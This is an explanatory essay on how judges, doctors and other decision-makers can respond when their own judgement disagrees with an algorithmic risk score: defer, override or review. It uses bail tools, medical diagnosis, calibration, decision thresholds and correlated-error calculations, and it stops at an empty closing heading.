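# When a decision-maker's judgement and an algorithmic risk prediction disagree: defer, overrule or review

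## What happens when a person and a risk score disagree?

A risk score is an algorithm's estimate of how likely a bad outcome is in a particular case, such as a defendant missing a court date, a mammogram showing cancer or a child coming to harm at home. Courts, hospitals, child protection agencies and employers give decision-makers these scores but usually leave the decision to them. Eventually, one of those people will look at a case and not believe the score. Economists, lawyers, doctors and philosophers disagree about what that person should do. Their dispute concerns high-stakes decisions made one case at a time, in which a person has the final say. Spam filters and card-fraud alerts raise other problems, because nobody looks at most of what they sort.

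For example, a judge at a bail hearing has to decide whether an arrested man waits for trial at home or in jail. A risk assessment tool uses his age and record to estimate a 35% chance that he will miss a court date or be arrested again. The court has set a threshold of 30%, so the tool recommends detention at or above that score and release below it. The judge has read the file and heard the man speak, and thinks the risk is more like 15%. This is a disputed case because her estimate supports release while the tool recommends detention. If she had put the risk at 32%, her estimate would still have differed from the tool's, but both would have supported detention.

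She can defer, following the recommendation against her own judgement, and the man goes to jail. She can override it and let him go. Or she can ask for a review, a further look at the case before the decision is final. A pretrial officer might ring the employer the man mentioned, or a colleague might read the file. A review takes staff time, and the man may sit in a cell while it goes on.

Tools of this kind are common in American courts. *Pretrial Assessment Tools* (2023), a summary by Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research, a project that helps courts adopt them, cites a 2019 survey in which close to two-thirds of jurisdictions used one. Not all jurisdictions that use a tool use it to decide on detention. In *Evidence to Move Forward*, Lovins and Magnuson (2026) report that judges in Multnomah County, Oregon, use the score only to decide how closely to monitor the people they release. The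 example is closer to the large mid-Atlantic city that Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, where the recommendation changes from release to detention at a cut-off in the score.

Bail is a clear example because judges are legally required to estimate the same risk that the tool predicts. Angelova and colleagues explain that a bail judge may consider a fact about the defendant only if it bears on the risk of misconduct before trial. A judge who kept the man in jail to teach him a lesson would be breaking that rule, whether or not she agreed with the 35% estimate.

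### Where the 35% comes from

Most pretrial tools are simpler than the word "algorithm" suggests. Developers take a large set of past cases, find the recorded facts that went along with missed court dates and new arrests, and give each fact a weight. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which the philanthropy Arnold Ventures developed, has nine items and needs no interview. Lovins and Magnuson describe how it scores the risk of missing court. One missed date in the past two years adds 2 points, and two or more add 4. An older missed date, any earlier conviction and a charge already pending at the time of the new offence each add 1. The tool sorts the totals, which run from 0 to 7, into six groups.

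Suppose the man at the hearing missed one date last year and has one old conviction. That gives him 3 points and puts him in group 4. Of the 1,142 people in group 4 in the Multnomah study, about 35% missed court. (The PSA scores missed dates and new arrests separately; the example rolls them into one figure for brevity.)

The 35% is a group rate. About 35 of every hundred people with records like his failed to turn up, and Lovins and Magnuson warn that the tool does not give the actual probability for any single person. Some of those hundred would never have missed a date and others were always likely to, but the nine items don't distinguish between them. If the judge has something to add, it is information about which of these two kinds of people the defendant is.

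Local policy usually sets the threshold. In *Man and Machine*, a review of research on risk assessment in criminal courts, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) call this choice normative because it determines how many needless detentions a court will accept to prevent one missed court date or new arrest. Severson, Ferguson and Goldberg (2025) note in *Scaling Pretrial Risk Assessment*, a study of the PSA in New Mexico, that each jurisdiction has its own table for turning scores into release conditions, so the same score can lead to different conditions in different places. With a threshold of 40%, the man's score would have come with a recommendation to release.

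An algorithm's recommendation also affects decisions separately from the risk score it is based on. Albright (2024), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, used a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in only some cases. Lenient recommendations increased lenient bail decisions by 40% in marginal cases.

### How good the scores are

Any judgement about accuracy has to start from the base rate, which is the share of all similar cases in which the outcome occurs. In the 10,872 felony cases that Severson and colleagues analysed, 24% of defendants missed court. A tool can err by marking someone as high-risk who would have turned up (a false positive) or marking someone as low-risk who does not (a false negative).

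We can count both using the New Mexico figures. The study gives the number of people at each PSA score from 1 to 6 and the share of them who came to court, so we can choose a cutoff score, treat everyone above it as high-risk, and see what would have happened. The courts in the study may not use either of these cutoffs.

| Who counts as high-risk | People marked high-risk | False positives | False negatives | All cases classified correctly |
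|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 0 | about 2,660 | 76% |
| Scores 4 to 6 | 2,914 | about 1,610 | about 1,350 | 73% |
| Scores 3 to 6 | 4,927 | about 3,070 | about 800 | 64% |

With the cutoff at 4, about 55% of the people marked high-risk came to court anyway, and about half of those who missed court had been marked low-risk. Lowering the cutoff to 3 catches about 550 more of the people who missed court, but it also wrongly marks nearly 1,500 more people as high-risk. Plain accuracy, shown in the last column, is a poor guide. A rule that marked nobody as high-risk would be no use to a judge, yet it would be right more often than either cutoff because most people come to court.

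Researchers therefore prefer a measure that does not depend on where the line falls. The area under the curve, or AUC, is the probability that a randomly chosen person who missed court had a higher score than a randomly chosen person who did not. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. At 0.65, the tool ranks such a pair correctly about 65 times in 100.

Desmarais, Zottola and colleagues (2021), in *Predictive validity of pretrial risk assessments*, reviewed 11 studies of six pretrial instruments and found AUC values from 0.64 to 0.73. Even at 0.73, if you compare a person who had the predicted outcome with one who did not, the tool ranks them in the wrong order roughly one time in four. The review calls these values "good to excellent", following the field's own scale. Such labels vary between reports, so the AUC values are a better guide. A validation report from Sonoma County,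 California (2023) counts 0.64 to 0.70 as good and anything from 0.71 as excellent. Severson and colleagues cite the same 2013 source for their scale but call 0.64 to 0.70 only fair.

Accuracy also varies within a single tool. In Multnomah County, the AUC for missed court dates was 0.633 overall but 0.587 for people on felony charges. The AUC for the PSA's separate warning of violent crime was 0.524, barely better than chance, and the county leaves that warning out of the report judges see. A judge deciding how far to trust a score needs the AUC for the outcome it predicts and the type of defendant in the case.

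Even a high AUC would not show that the tool is calibrated, meaning that about 35% of the people it scores at 35% go on to miss court or face a new arrest. AUC depends only on the order of the scores. A tool that overstated every risk by a fifth would rank people as well as a calibrated one, but the man's true risk would be about 29%, which is under the threshold. A tool that is calibrated in one place may also not be calibrated in another. People with the PSA's top score for missing court did so about 51% of the time in the New Mexico sample and 43% of the time in Multnomah County, Oregon, though only the New Mexico sample was limited to felonies. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi complain that very few validation studies report calibration. For a judge whose decision depends on the difference between 35% and 30%, calibration probably matters more than AUC.

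The judge's forecasts also have an error rate, which usually nobody has measured, so none of this is a reason to prefer her judgement. Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research cites a 1996 meta-analysis of 136 studies from education, psychology and criminal justice, in which statistical tools predicted better on average than professionals relying on their own judgement. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi find that comparisons in criminal courts have mixed results and are hard to do well.

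### Knowledge or noise

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi offer a simple model of why two estimates of the same risk might differ by 20 points. Let X be the recorded facts about a case, such as age, charges and criminal history. The algorithm's prediction, f(X), depends only on those facts. The judge's estimate, g(X, U, ε), also depends on U, the facts she knows that bear on the risk but aren't in any database, and on ε, which is noise. Noise includes fatigue, the defendant's manner, and anything else vivid in the courtroom that has little or no bearing on what he will do. The functions f and g also differ, so she and the algorithm could weigh the same missed court date differently.

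In this model the judge has an advantage, U (facts the score doesn't record), and a handicap, ε (noise), and either could explain the 20-point gap between 35% and 15%. Perhaps the man has told the court that he started a job last week and that his sister will drive him to the hearing, neither of which the PSA takes into account. Or perhaps the judge has just heard three serious cases in a row and the man looks harmless by comparison. The two can feel the same to the judge. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi count expressions of remorse as unrecorded facts and demeanour as noise, but a judge watching a man speak takes in both at once.

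If the 35% is calibrated, the job and the sister would justify lowering it to 15% only if they were about three times as common among people with his record who stay out of trouble as among those who do not. Lowering it to just under 30%, where the recommendation changes, would require them to be only about 1.3 times as common. The judge's 15% could therefore be well off, and she could still be right to release him. But she has to guess the ratio, because nobody has a table of such ratios for facts like having a sister with a car.

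Economists call U private information. Angelova and colleagues found that most judges in the city they studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. They frame the problem as whether overrides add private information or reintroduce the human mistakes the algorithm was meant to remove. If the judge could tell which she was acting on, she could override when she had private information and defer otherwise. She usually cannot, which is largely why a review is worth considering. For example, a phone call to the employer can confirm or rule out a hunch about a job.

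The outcome will not show whose estimate was right either. If she detains the man, he cannot miss a court date, so she never finds out whether he would have. If she releases him and he turns up, that fits her 15% estimate and fits the tool's 35% nearly as well, since the tool's figure implies a 65% chance that he would turn up. Researchers use the term "selective labels problem" for situations where outcomes are visible only for some cases, here the defendants whom judges released. The problem affects the tools as well as the judges. Bechtel, Cohen and colleagues point out in *Evidence Over Imitation* that developers build pretrial tools only on the behaviour of released defendants, who probably posed lower risks than those who stayed in jail.

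Two biases can also affect how people respond to a score. Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated aid too readily, by accepting its errors or by missing what it fails to flag. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to discount an algorithm's advice even when it is more accurate than the alternative. Either could determine the judge's decision in the bail case before she has weighed anything. If she sees 35% at the top of the file when she opens it, she might never arrive at her own estimate of 15%. Or she might keep to 15% because she dislikes numbers produced by a machine.

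## What can the disagreement be about?

The bail judge's 15% and the tool's 35% are different estimates of the same risk, but people can also disagree about a case when they accept the same estimate. Two judges could both accept 35%, and one could detain the man while the other released him. A dispute can also start with a clerk's mistake in the file. It helps to find the cause before choosing a response, because a judge won't discover a clerk's mistake by thinking harder about the man, and correcting the file still leaves open how much risk a court should accept.

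### Disputes about the estimate

The simplest cause is a wrong or missing input. In July 2017 a San Francisco judge followed the PSA's recommendation and released a man a week after police had arrested him for gun possession. Five days later, prosecutors alleged, he took part in a robbery in which his companion shot a photographer dead. WGBH reported in *Did a Bail Reform Algorithm Contribute to This San Francisco Man's Murder?* (2017) that staff at the nonprofit that prepared the assessment had apparently miscounted the days he had spent in jail, which made the score wrong. In theory, the judge also had the man's criminal record and could have noticed the error. Child protection workers have also received wrongly calculated scores.

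A judge who suspects this should check whether the facts behind the score are right and complete. Suppose last year's missed court date belongs to another man with the same name. Without it, the man at the bail hearing has 1 point instead of 3 and drops from group 4 to group 2. The judge doesn't need to override the score. Someone can correct the file and rerun the tool, and the dispute may disappear. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, argue that the people a score affects should also be able to see the recorded facts and test how different ones change the result.

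Official checks for such errors can cover few assessments. The San Francisco Superior Court's *Response to San Francisco Pretrials’ (SF Pretrial) Outcome Data* (2026) reports that sheriff's staff reviewed 22 assessments, in a city that produces about 8,000 a year, and rated them 98% accurate. The court objected that the sample was far too small. A single faulty assessment among 22 would lower the accuracy to 95%, so the 98% presumably counts separate items. With nine items on each form, a 2% error rate means about four mistakes among 198 items, possibly in four different people's assessments.

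Even if the inputs are right, the decision-maker may know something the algorithm wasn't given. Some agencies arrange this on purpose. *Better Together?* (2025) describes a child protection field experiment in which the algorithm received only a family's history, while caseworkers also knew about the current concerns. In *Discretion in the Loop* (2025), Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues looked for signs of such information at Georgia State University, where software flagged students at risk of dropping out and advisers decided how to help them. Five advisers recorded which of 20 kinds of help they gave in 5,269 meetings.

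If advisers had relied only on the database and their help had made no difference, students with similar records should have done equally well later, whether or not they got a particular kind of help. For five kinds of help, students who got the help and students who did not had different results. From this, Schechtman and colleagues estimate that advisers plausibly used facts the algorithm lacked to target about two in three of their interventions. The advisers' notes mention money troubles, career plans and personal circumstances. The test cannot prove expertise, as the researchers acknowledge, because the same pattern could appear if a kind of help worked and advisers gave it out at random.

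A decision-maker can check whether they have private information by trying to name the fact and thinking how a colleague would verify it. Freiesleben and colleagues suggest that dated drafts of the essay could be such a fact when a student is accused of cheating. Overriding the prediction makes sense if the fact is confirmed and moves the risk across the threshold.

Sometimes the judge cannot name any such fact. She and the PSA have the same record, but she gives last year's missed court date much less weight. Judges also differ from one another in how they weigh the same facts. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) reports that, for 17 of 21 judges, a short series of yes-or-no questions about recorded facts such as age and pending cases could reproduce at least 85% of decisions. The facts that mattered most varied substantially from judge to judge. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi also cite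 evidence that bail judges as a group put too much weight on the current charge, so they tend to release high-risk people held on minor charges and to treat low-risk people as dangerous when the charge is serious.

The case for deferring is strongest here, because the tool's weights come from the outcomes of many past cases, while selective labels deprive the judge of much of the feedback that might have corrected their own weights. That argument fails if the tool predicts badly for this type of defendant, as the PSA did for some groups in Multnomah County. It also helps to recheck the file first, because *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* traces many apparent inconsistencies to gaps in records.

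### Disputes that a better estimate would not settle

A tool can accurately predict an outcome that is only a stand-in for what the decision-maker cares about. Courts want to prevent crime, but developers usually have to count arrests or convictions. The choice of measure can greatly affect the result. In 2025, by the sheriff's figures, 94% of the people under pretrial supervision in San Francisco avoided being brought to court on a new charge or a probation or parole violation. The San Francisco Superior Court counted new arrests instead and found that 69.5% had none. Part of the gap may come from timing, since the court did not know when each person's supervision ended and assumed that it lasted as long as the case. David Mauroff, who runs the nonprofit that supervises them, told Mission Local (2026) that an arrest does not amount to an offence when the law presumes people innocent.

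Arrests also miss crimes. *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (2021) finds that the chance of arrest for a violent crime varies widely with the type of offence and the place, and warns that tools trained on arrests can severely underestimate the risk from some groups, such as sex offenders. A judge therefore cannot fix the problem by subtracting a fixed amount from every score. If the predicted event is not the harm she is trying to prevent, the tool's accuracy gives her little reason to defer. The PSA's separate score for missed court dates may be more useful to her than its score for new arrests, since Dyevre and Shahvaroughi have more confidence in outcomes that do not depend on how many police officers a district has.

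Suppose the judge accepts the 35% prediction but still wants to release the man, because she would detain only above 50%. Her threshold differs from the court's. A threshold reflects how harmful each of the two possible errors is. Let *a* be the harm of a needless detention and *b* the harm of releasing someone who then misses court or is arrested. If the man's risk is *p*, releasing him brings an expected harm of *p* × *b*, and detaining him brings (1 − *p*) × *a*. Detention has the lower expected harm when *p* is greater than *a* / (*a* + *b*).

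*Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value* (Shah, Mandal and Azhar, 2026) uses the same rule for medical decisions. If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 1/2. If missing a disease is five times as bad as treating a healthy person, it falls to 1/6, and if needless treatment is five times as bad, it rises to 5/6. The court's 30% threshold therefore implies that a wrongful release is about 2.3 times as bad as a needless detention, while the judge with a 50% threshold thinks they are equally bad. Calling the man's employer will not settle this disagreement, because it is about how bad each error is.

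Thresholds also determine which disagreements can affect the decision. Shah and colleagues combined a chest X-ray model with five radiologists' readings of 500 images for five conditions, which gave 25 pairs of reader and condition. They then estimated when a radiologist's reading would change the best decision. With a threshold of 1/2, readings that improved the prediction also tended to improve the decision in all 25 pairs. With the same readings and a threshold of 5/6, 18 pairs contained no image on which the reading would have changed the best decision. Even among the tenth of images where radiologist and model differed most, an average of 97% had no estimated effect on the decision. These calculations used assumed costs, and no patient's treatment depended on them.

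People can also agree on an action while disagreeing about the risk. Pozzi and Jongsma, in *Embracing Human-AI Disagreement in Medicine*, describe a 68-year-old whose symptoms could come from the heart or the stomach. The doctor suspects the stomach and plans outpatient follow-up, while the hospital's system gives a high probability of a cardiac event and recommends admission. A doctor might agree to admit the patient despite what seems to be a disagreement about facts, because missing a heart problem, even an unlikely one, would be far worse than an unnecessary night in hospital.

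Freiesleben and colleagues separate objections to a threshold from claims that a score is wrong about a particular person. A good test for a threshold dispute is whether the decision-maker would act differently even if she believed the score. If she would, the right response depends largely on who is entitled to set the threshold. A judge who thinks the court's threshold is too low should argue for a higher one. If she quietly applies her own, defendants with the same risk will be jailed or released depending on which judge they get. But when a patient is deciding about her own body, it seems right for her doctor to use her threshold.

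Finally, the two sides may agree on the risk and differ about what to do. A 35% chance that a man will miss court does not show whether jail, supervision or a reminder call would be the best response. The alerts at Georgia State had the same limit, because a student in danger of dropping out might need a tutor or money for rent. Schechtman and colleagues point to earlier research showing that accurate prediction is not enough to choose an effective intervention. Georgia State's advising programme was part of a trial at eleven institutions. The design included early warnings at all of them, but only Georgia State showed significant benefits. The reasons are uncertain, but the warnings were evidently not enough to help students everywhere.

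A decision-maker can accept a risk score but disagree with the recommended action. That disagreement should be judged by whether anyone has evidence that the action works better than the alternative. A risk score alone is not such evidence, so a decision-maker who knows of a better action has good reason to override the recommendation.

### The embolism case

Many disputes mix several of these causes. In *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine*, Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma (2026) argue against a single policy for all of them and work through a hypothetical case. A 75-year-old comes to the emergency department with sudden breathlessness, mild chest pain and a racing heart. A scan shows a small pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in an artery of the lung. Untreated embolisms can kill up to 30% of patients, and the standard treatment is an anticoagulant, a drug that prevents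 clotting. But anticoagulants can cause serious bleeding, and this patient has chronic kidney disease and has bled from the gut before. Clots this small may not always need treatment, and clinical guidelines leave the choice to the doctor.

An imaginary system called PE-TER, which performs about as well as doctors, recommends a full dose. Dr Parker, an experienced clinician, would give no drug and monitor the patient closely. They agree that there is a clot and disagree only about treatment.

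Parker has information that PE-TER lacks. She can see that the patient is stable and has heard about a bad experience with anticoagulants, while PE-TER may have relied mainly on the scan. They may weigh the earlier bleed differently, if PE-TER had it on record. Their recommendations also give different weight to the possible harms. Pozzi and colleagues point out that both recommendations are cautious, since the full dose guards against the clot and monitoring guards against a bleed. The patient's fear of the drug matters mostly for that weighting of harms, because it does not make a bleed more likely but is a reason to count the treatment as worse for this person.

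The input may also be faulty. In Pozzi and colleagues' account, PE-TER compares the patient with others who were stable and otherwise healthy, but this patient has kidney disease and a history of bleeding. Parker should check whether the system received those facts before she gives its recommendation any weight.

If they did, she could reasonably choose a short course of anticoagulant, which would treat the existing clot with a lower risk of bleeding. A compromise is possible here because treatment comes in degrees and the two recommendations guard against different harms, so one option can reduce both. If Parker and PE-TER had disagreed about whether there was a clot, she could have repeated the scan, but there would have been no answer in between. Pozzi and colleagues regard the short course as a use of PE-TER's output rather than an override, since Parker would otherwise have given no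 drug. The short course could still be a mistake if PE-TER never had the record of the bleed, since the patient would then be exposed to the drug because of a gap in the file.

### When another model would give another score

Even with correct inputs, a score depends partly on choices that have nothing to do with the person. If the developer had trained the bail tool on different years of data, it might have been just as accurate overall but put the man's risk at 28%. Researchers call this predictive multiplicity.

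Freiesleben and colleagues show how disagreement among equally good models limits confidence in a recommendation. Suppose that 70 of 100 such models recommend detention and 30 recommend release. Then 30 models are wrong if detention is the right recommendation on the recorded facts, and 70 are wrong if release is. A court that picked one of these models at random therefore had at least a 30% chance of getting a wrong recommendation for the defendant. The judge cannot see this from a single score, but the court could run several models and tell her when they disagree.

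When two similarly accurate models rank people differently, a human decision-maker might stop the choice of model from affecting anyone. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) tested this at a selective American university in 2022. The researchers built two models to predict an applicant's chance of admission from the university's past decisions. One was trained on a single year's applicants and the other on two years'. Their accuracy was similar, with AUCs of 0.87 and 0.88 on one set of applicants, but 73% of the 19,545 applicants fell in different tenths of the two rankings. For each application, admissions officers saw the score from one model, chosen at random, and did not know which model had produced it.

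When the models differed, showing officers the higher score raised the admission rate by 0.42 percentage points, a difference that chance could easily explain (*p* = 0.21). The effect did not grow steadily as the gap between the scores widened. The differences between the models evidently had little effect on the officers' decisions, but it is unclear whether the officers corrected for them. The experiment could not distinguish officers who ignored the scores from officers who used them but discounted small differences.

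The result also doesn't rule out an effect that would matter to applicants. Only about 4% of the applicants on whom the models differed got in, and the data are compatible with an increase of about one percentage point, so a lucky draw could have improved someone's chances by a quarter. The university presented the score as a rough guide for directing attention, with no threshold or recommendation. The bail judges in Albright's study received explicit recommendations, which did change their decisions. The result may therefore not hold where a threshold turns a small difference in scores into a different recommendation.

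The responses below are starting points, since one case can belong in several rows.

| What the dispute is about | Response it favours |
|---|---|
| A wrong or missing input | Review: correct the file and rerun the score |
| Private information | Override if the fact is reliable and moves the risk across the threshold; review if it needs checking |
| The same facts, weighed differently | Defer if the tool predicts this outcome well for people like this one |
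| A stand-in for what matters | Override if the stand-in is a poor guide in this case, and ask for a tool that predicts something closer to the real concern |
| The same risk, different thresholds | Defer if someone else has the authority to set the threshold, and take the objection to them; in medicine, use the patient's threshold |
| The same risk, different actions | Override if there is evidence for a better action, including a middle course |
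| Equally accurate models that split | Review, because the score gives little reason to defer |

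## How likely is each side to be right, and when is a review worth its cost?

Suppose a doctor and an algorithm each judge from an X-ray whether a bone is broken. Over many patients, the algorithm is right 80% of the time and the doctor 70%. When they disagree, the algorithm's chance of being right is lower than 80%, because in most of the cases it gets right, the doctor is right too, so they agree.

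### Who is right in a disputed case

Let *a* now be the algorithm's accuracy and *h* the person's. Suppose their errors are independent, so a mistake by one doesn't change the chance of a mistake by the other. Multiplying the accuracies then gives the share of cases of each kind.

| | Doctor right | Doctor wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm right | 56% | 24% |
| Algorithm wrong | 14% | 6% |

Two answers to a yes-or-no question can differ only if one is right and the other is wrong. Disputes therefore make up 24% + 14% = 38% of cases, and the algorithm is right in 24 out of every 38, or 63%. In general, its chance of being right in a dispute is:

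*a*(1 − *h*) / [*a*(1 − *h*) + *h*(1 − *a*)]

A doctor who overrides the algorithm here has a 37% chance of being right, unless something sets this case apart from the other disputed ones. She has to take *a* and *h* from past cases. If she lowered her opinion of the algorithm because it disagreed with her about this X-ray, she would be assuming her own reading was correct.

On the same figures, how the hospital handles disputes affects only the 38% of cases where exactly one side is right. Under any policy, it decides correctly in the 56% where both are right and wrongly in the 6% where both are wrong.

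| What happens in a dispute | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|
| The doctor always overrides | 70% |
| A coin toss decides | 75% |
| An independent reviewer decides, and is right 60% of the time | 78.8% |
| The doctor always defers | 80% |
| An independent reviewer decides, and is right 75% of the time | 84.5% |
| A reviewer who never errs decides | 94% |

A reviewer who is right in 60% of disputes does worse than deferring to the algorithm, which is right in 63% of them. A review improves accuracy only if the reviewer is right more than 63% of the time on disputed cases, which may be harder than average. A colleague who is right about 75% of all X-rays might be right about only 60% of those on which a doctor and an algorithm disagree.

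The mathematics of voting gives another way to find the break-even accuracy. A reviewer who settles disputes is in effect the third voter in a majority of three, since the third vote matters only when the first two split. In *Are Two Better than One?*, Ben-Yashar and Nitzan give each independent voter with accuracy *p* a weight of ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), the logarithm of the odds that the voter is right. A majority of three beats its best member if the other two weights add up to more than that member's. The algorithm's weight is 1.39 and the doctor's is 0.85, so the reviewer's must be more than 0.54, which corresponds to an accuracy of 63%. The same condition sets an upper limit of about 90%, above which the reviewer outweighs the other two together and the hospital would do better to have that person read every X-ray alone, if there were time.

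With the 75% reviewer, the hospital reviews 38 of every 100 cases and gets 4.5 more right answers than it would by deferring, or about one more for every eight or nine reviews. Whether the reviews are worthwhile depends on what each one costs and how much harm a wrong answer does, which an accuracy figure doesn't measure.

### When the outcome is rare

Overall accuracy also lumps together two kinds of dispute, one in which the algorithm says yes and the person no, and the reverse. For a rare outcome that can be badly misleading. Take a disease that 1% of patients have. A doctor catches 80% of the patients who have it (her sensitivity) and correctly clears 95% of those who do not (her specificity). The algorithm's figures are 85% and 94%. If their errors are independent among the sick and among the healthy, 100,000 patients divide like this:

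| Algorithm | Doctor | Patients | With the disease | Chance of disease |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flags | Flags | 977 | 680 | about 70% |
| Flags | Clears | 5,813 | 170 | about 2.9% |
| Clears | Flags | 4,773 | 120 | about 2.5% |
| Clears | Clears | 88,437 | 30 | about 0.03% |

When the doctor and the algorithm disagree about a patient, whichever of them has cleared the patient is right about 97% of the time, because the disease is so rare. The algorithm's warnings are usually wrong in these disputes, but that doesn't make them worse than the doctor's, which are wrong about as often. The formula for overall accuracy gives the algorithm a 46% chance of being right in a dispute. That is correct for all disputes taken together, but the algorithm's chance is about 3% when it has flagged the patient and about 97% when it has cleared them.

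The doctor could still be wrong to ignore the warnings. A patient she clears but the algorithm flags is about 86 times as likely to have the disease as one they both clear. The algorithm flags about 6% of the patients she clears, and this group includes 170 of the 200 sick patients she would miss on her own. Reviewing the group could therefore find most of the cases she misses, although nearly every patient in it is healthy.

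### When a review pays

A review is worth doing when the expected gain from a changed decision is greater than the cost of looking. Suppose that a patient has a probability *p* of disease and that without a review the doctor would send them home. Let *M* be the harm of missing the disease, *F* the harm of testing a healthy person further, and *c* the cost of the review. If the reviewer catches a share *s* of the sick and correctly clears a share *t* of the healthy, a review pays when:

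*p* × *s* × *M* − (1 − *p*)(1 − *t*) × *F* > *c*

The first term is the benefit of catching a disease that the doctor would have missed. The second is the harm the reviewer causes by sending healthy people for tests. Both terms count only decisions that the review changes, so a reviewer who also sends everyone home adds the cost of the review without any benefit.

Suppose the reviewer catches 80% of the sick and clears 90% of the healthy in the group of 5,813. Suppose also that missing the disease is 20 times as bad as a needless round of tests, and that a review costs a twentieth as much as those tests. The reviewer then finds 136 of the 170 sick patients and sends 564 healthy ones for tests. Measured in needless rounds of tests, the benefit is 2,720, the harm is 564 and the reviews cost 291, for a net gain of about 1,865. If the same reviewer looked at all 88,437 patients whom both sides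 had cleared, they would find 24 sick people and send more than 8,800 healthy ones for tests, which would be a large net loss.

Doctors have long used a rule of this kind to decide whether to order a test. As *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* explains, Pauker and Kassirer replaced the single threshold for treatment with two. Below the lower one, the doctor should neither test nor treat. Above the upper one, she should treat without waiting for a test. Only in between is the test worth having. *Determining the Optimal Sequence of Multiple Tests* gives formulas for both thresholds that allow for the cost of the test and any harm it does. With a review in place of the test, they become:

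- lower threshold: [(1 − *t*)*F* + *c*] / [(1 − *t*)*F* + *sM*]
- upper threshold: [*tF* − *c*] / [*tF* + (1 − *s*)*M*]

In the example, the two thresholds are about 0.9% and 17%. The risk in both kinds of dispute falls between them, at 2.9% and 2.5%. Patients whom both sides cleared are far below the lower threshold, and those whom both flagged are far above the upper one and should go straight for tests. Disagreement is a good reason for review here because it identifies the patients whose risk is in the range where a second look can help.

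Whether a review is worthwhile depends on the harm each kind of error would do and the burden of the review itself. If missing the disease were only five times as bad as a needless round of tests, the doctor should overrule the algorithm's warnings without a review. If it were 150 times as bad, she should skip the review and test every patient the algorithm flagged. The burden of a review also includes any delay, such as extra nights in a cell for the man at the bail hearing.

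### Shared errors

It is convenient to assume that the decision-maker's errors and the algorithm's are independent, but this is usually false. When a doctor and an algorithm use the same X-ray, a blurred image can cause both to err. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) points out that people who never speak to each other can still make correlated errors because they rely on the same evidence or learned the same methods.

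Suppose the algorithm is still right in 80% of cases and the doctor in 70%, but both are wrong in 15% of cases instead of 6%. The algorithm alone is then wrong in 5% of cases and the doctor alone in 15%, so they disagree in 20% of cases instead of 38%, and the algorithm is right in three-quarters of those disputes. A reviewer must now be right in more than 75% of disputes to improve on always following the algorithm. A reviewer who is right in exactly 75% used to add 4.5 points to accuracy but now adds nothing, and even a perfect reviewer could raise accuracy only to 85%.

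A hospital can find its break-even without assuming independence. The share of cases in which only the algorithm is right, minus the share in which only the doctor is right, always equals *a* − *h*. If *D* is the share of cases in dispute, the algorithm's chance of being right in a dispute is therefore:

1/2 + (*a* − *h*) / (2*D*)

If one side is 10 percentage points more accurate than the other, it is right in 63% of disagreements when *D*, the share of cases on which they disagree, is 38%, and in 75% when *D* is 20%. For a given difference in accuracy, the less often the two sides disagree, the more likely the less accurate side is to be wrong when they do.

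Data on how often each side is right exist for COMPAS, a commercial risk assessment tool that American courts use. In *Investigating Human + Machine Complementarity for Recidivism Predictions*, Tan, Adebayo and colleagues (2018) reanalysed an experiment in which online workers read descriptions of 1,000 defendants and predicted who would reoffend within two years. Twenty workers judged each defendant, and the researchers averaged their answers. The averaged human predictions and COMPAS were both about 65% accurate.

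| | Share of defendants | Share if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 49.0% | 42% |
| Only COMPAS right | 16.2% | 23% |
| Only the human score right | 15.9% | 23% |
| Both wrong | 18.9% | 12% |

The two sides disagreed less often than they would have if their judgements had been independent, and they were wrong together more often. They disagreed about nearly a third of the defendants, and in those cases each side was right about equally often. An arbiter that always picked the correct side could have raised accuracy from 65% to 81%. To try to build one, the researchers trained models to predict the outcome in disputed cases from the defendants' recorded facts and both scores. The best model had an AUC of 0.60, not much better than guessing. A model given the recorded facts and the human score but not the COMPAS score reached 0.59, a difference well within the margin of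 error.

The arbiter failed because nothing in the data showed which side was right. The workers and COMPAS both relied heavily on age and the number of earlier offences, and the defendants COMPAS predicted correctly looked much like those the workers predicted correctly. So the humans and the tool can disagree on many cases even when combining their predictions would gain little.

The study is weak evidence about judges, as the researchers acknowledge. The workers had no experience of criminal justice and saw only a few recorded facts, so they had none of the private information a judge might have. It is better evidence about reviewers who see only the same short file as the tool, and it suggests they would struggle.

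Other pairings give quite different results. *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (Zöller, Berger and colleagues, 2025) combined doctors' diagnoses with those of five language models on 2,133 written cases. When a model left the correct diagnosis off its list of five, an individual doctor named it 30% to 38% of the time. Mixed groups did better than groups of only doctors or only models. Those models are now several generations old, and newer ones probably miss fewer diagnoses. But the gain came from doctors and models making different mistakes, so a weaker partner can still help. The worst model did worse than the average doctor but generally improved the doctors' results slightly.

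Language models sometimes make the same mistakes as people. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (Byun and Wilder, 2026) compared people's forecasts with a language model's. Their errors had a correlation of 0.96 on one set of questions about future events and 0.22 on another about the results of social science experiments. Prompting the model for contrarian reasoning made the second correlation negative, but combining the forecasts then reduced the error by only about 6% compared with the best use of the human forecasts alone. An organisation cannot tell in advance which of these situations it is in, so it has to measure how often the two sides are wrong together.

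Shared evidence can also mislead someone combining two opinions. If the bail judge sees the tool's 35% and raises it because the man missed a court date last year, she counts the missed date twice, since the tool has already added points for it. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) models people who treat an AI's advice as independent of what they already know. When the two overlap moderately, advice from a weak AI makes these people's decisions worse than no advice would, even though it contains some new information. A reviewer who sees two opinions drawn from one file can make the same mistake.

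### Averages that do not hold for the case

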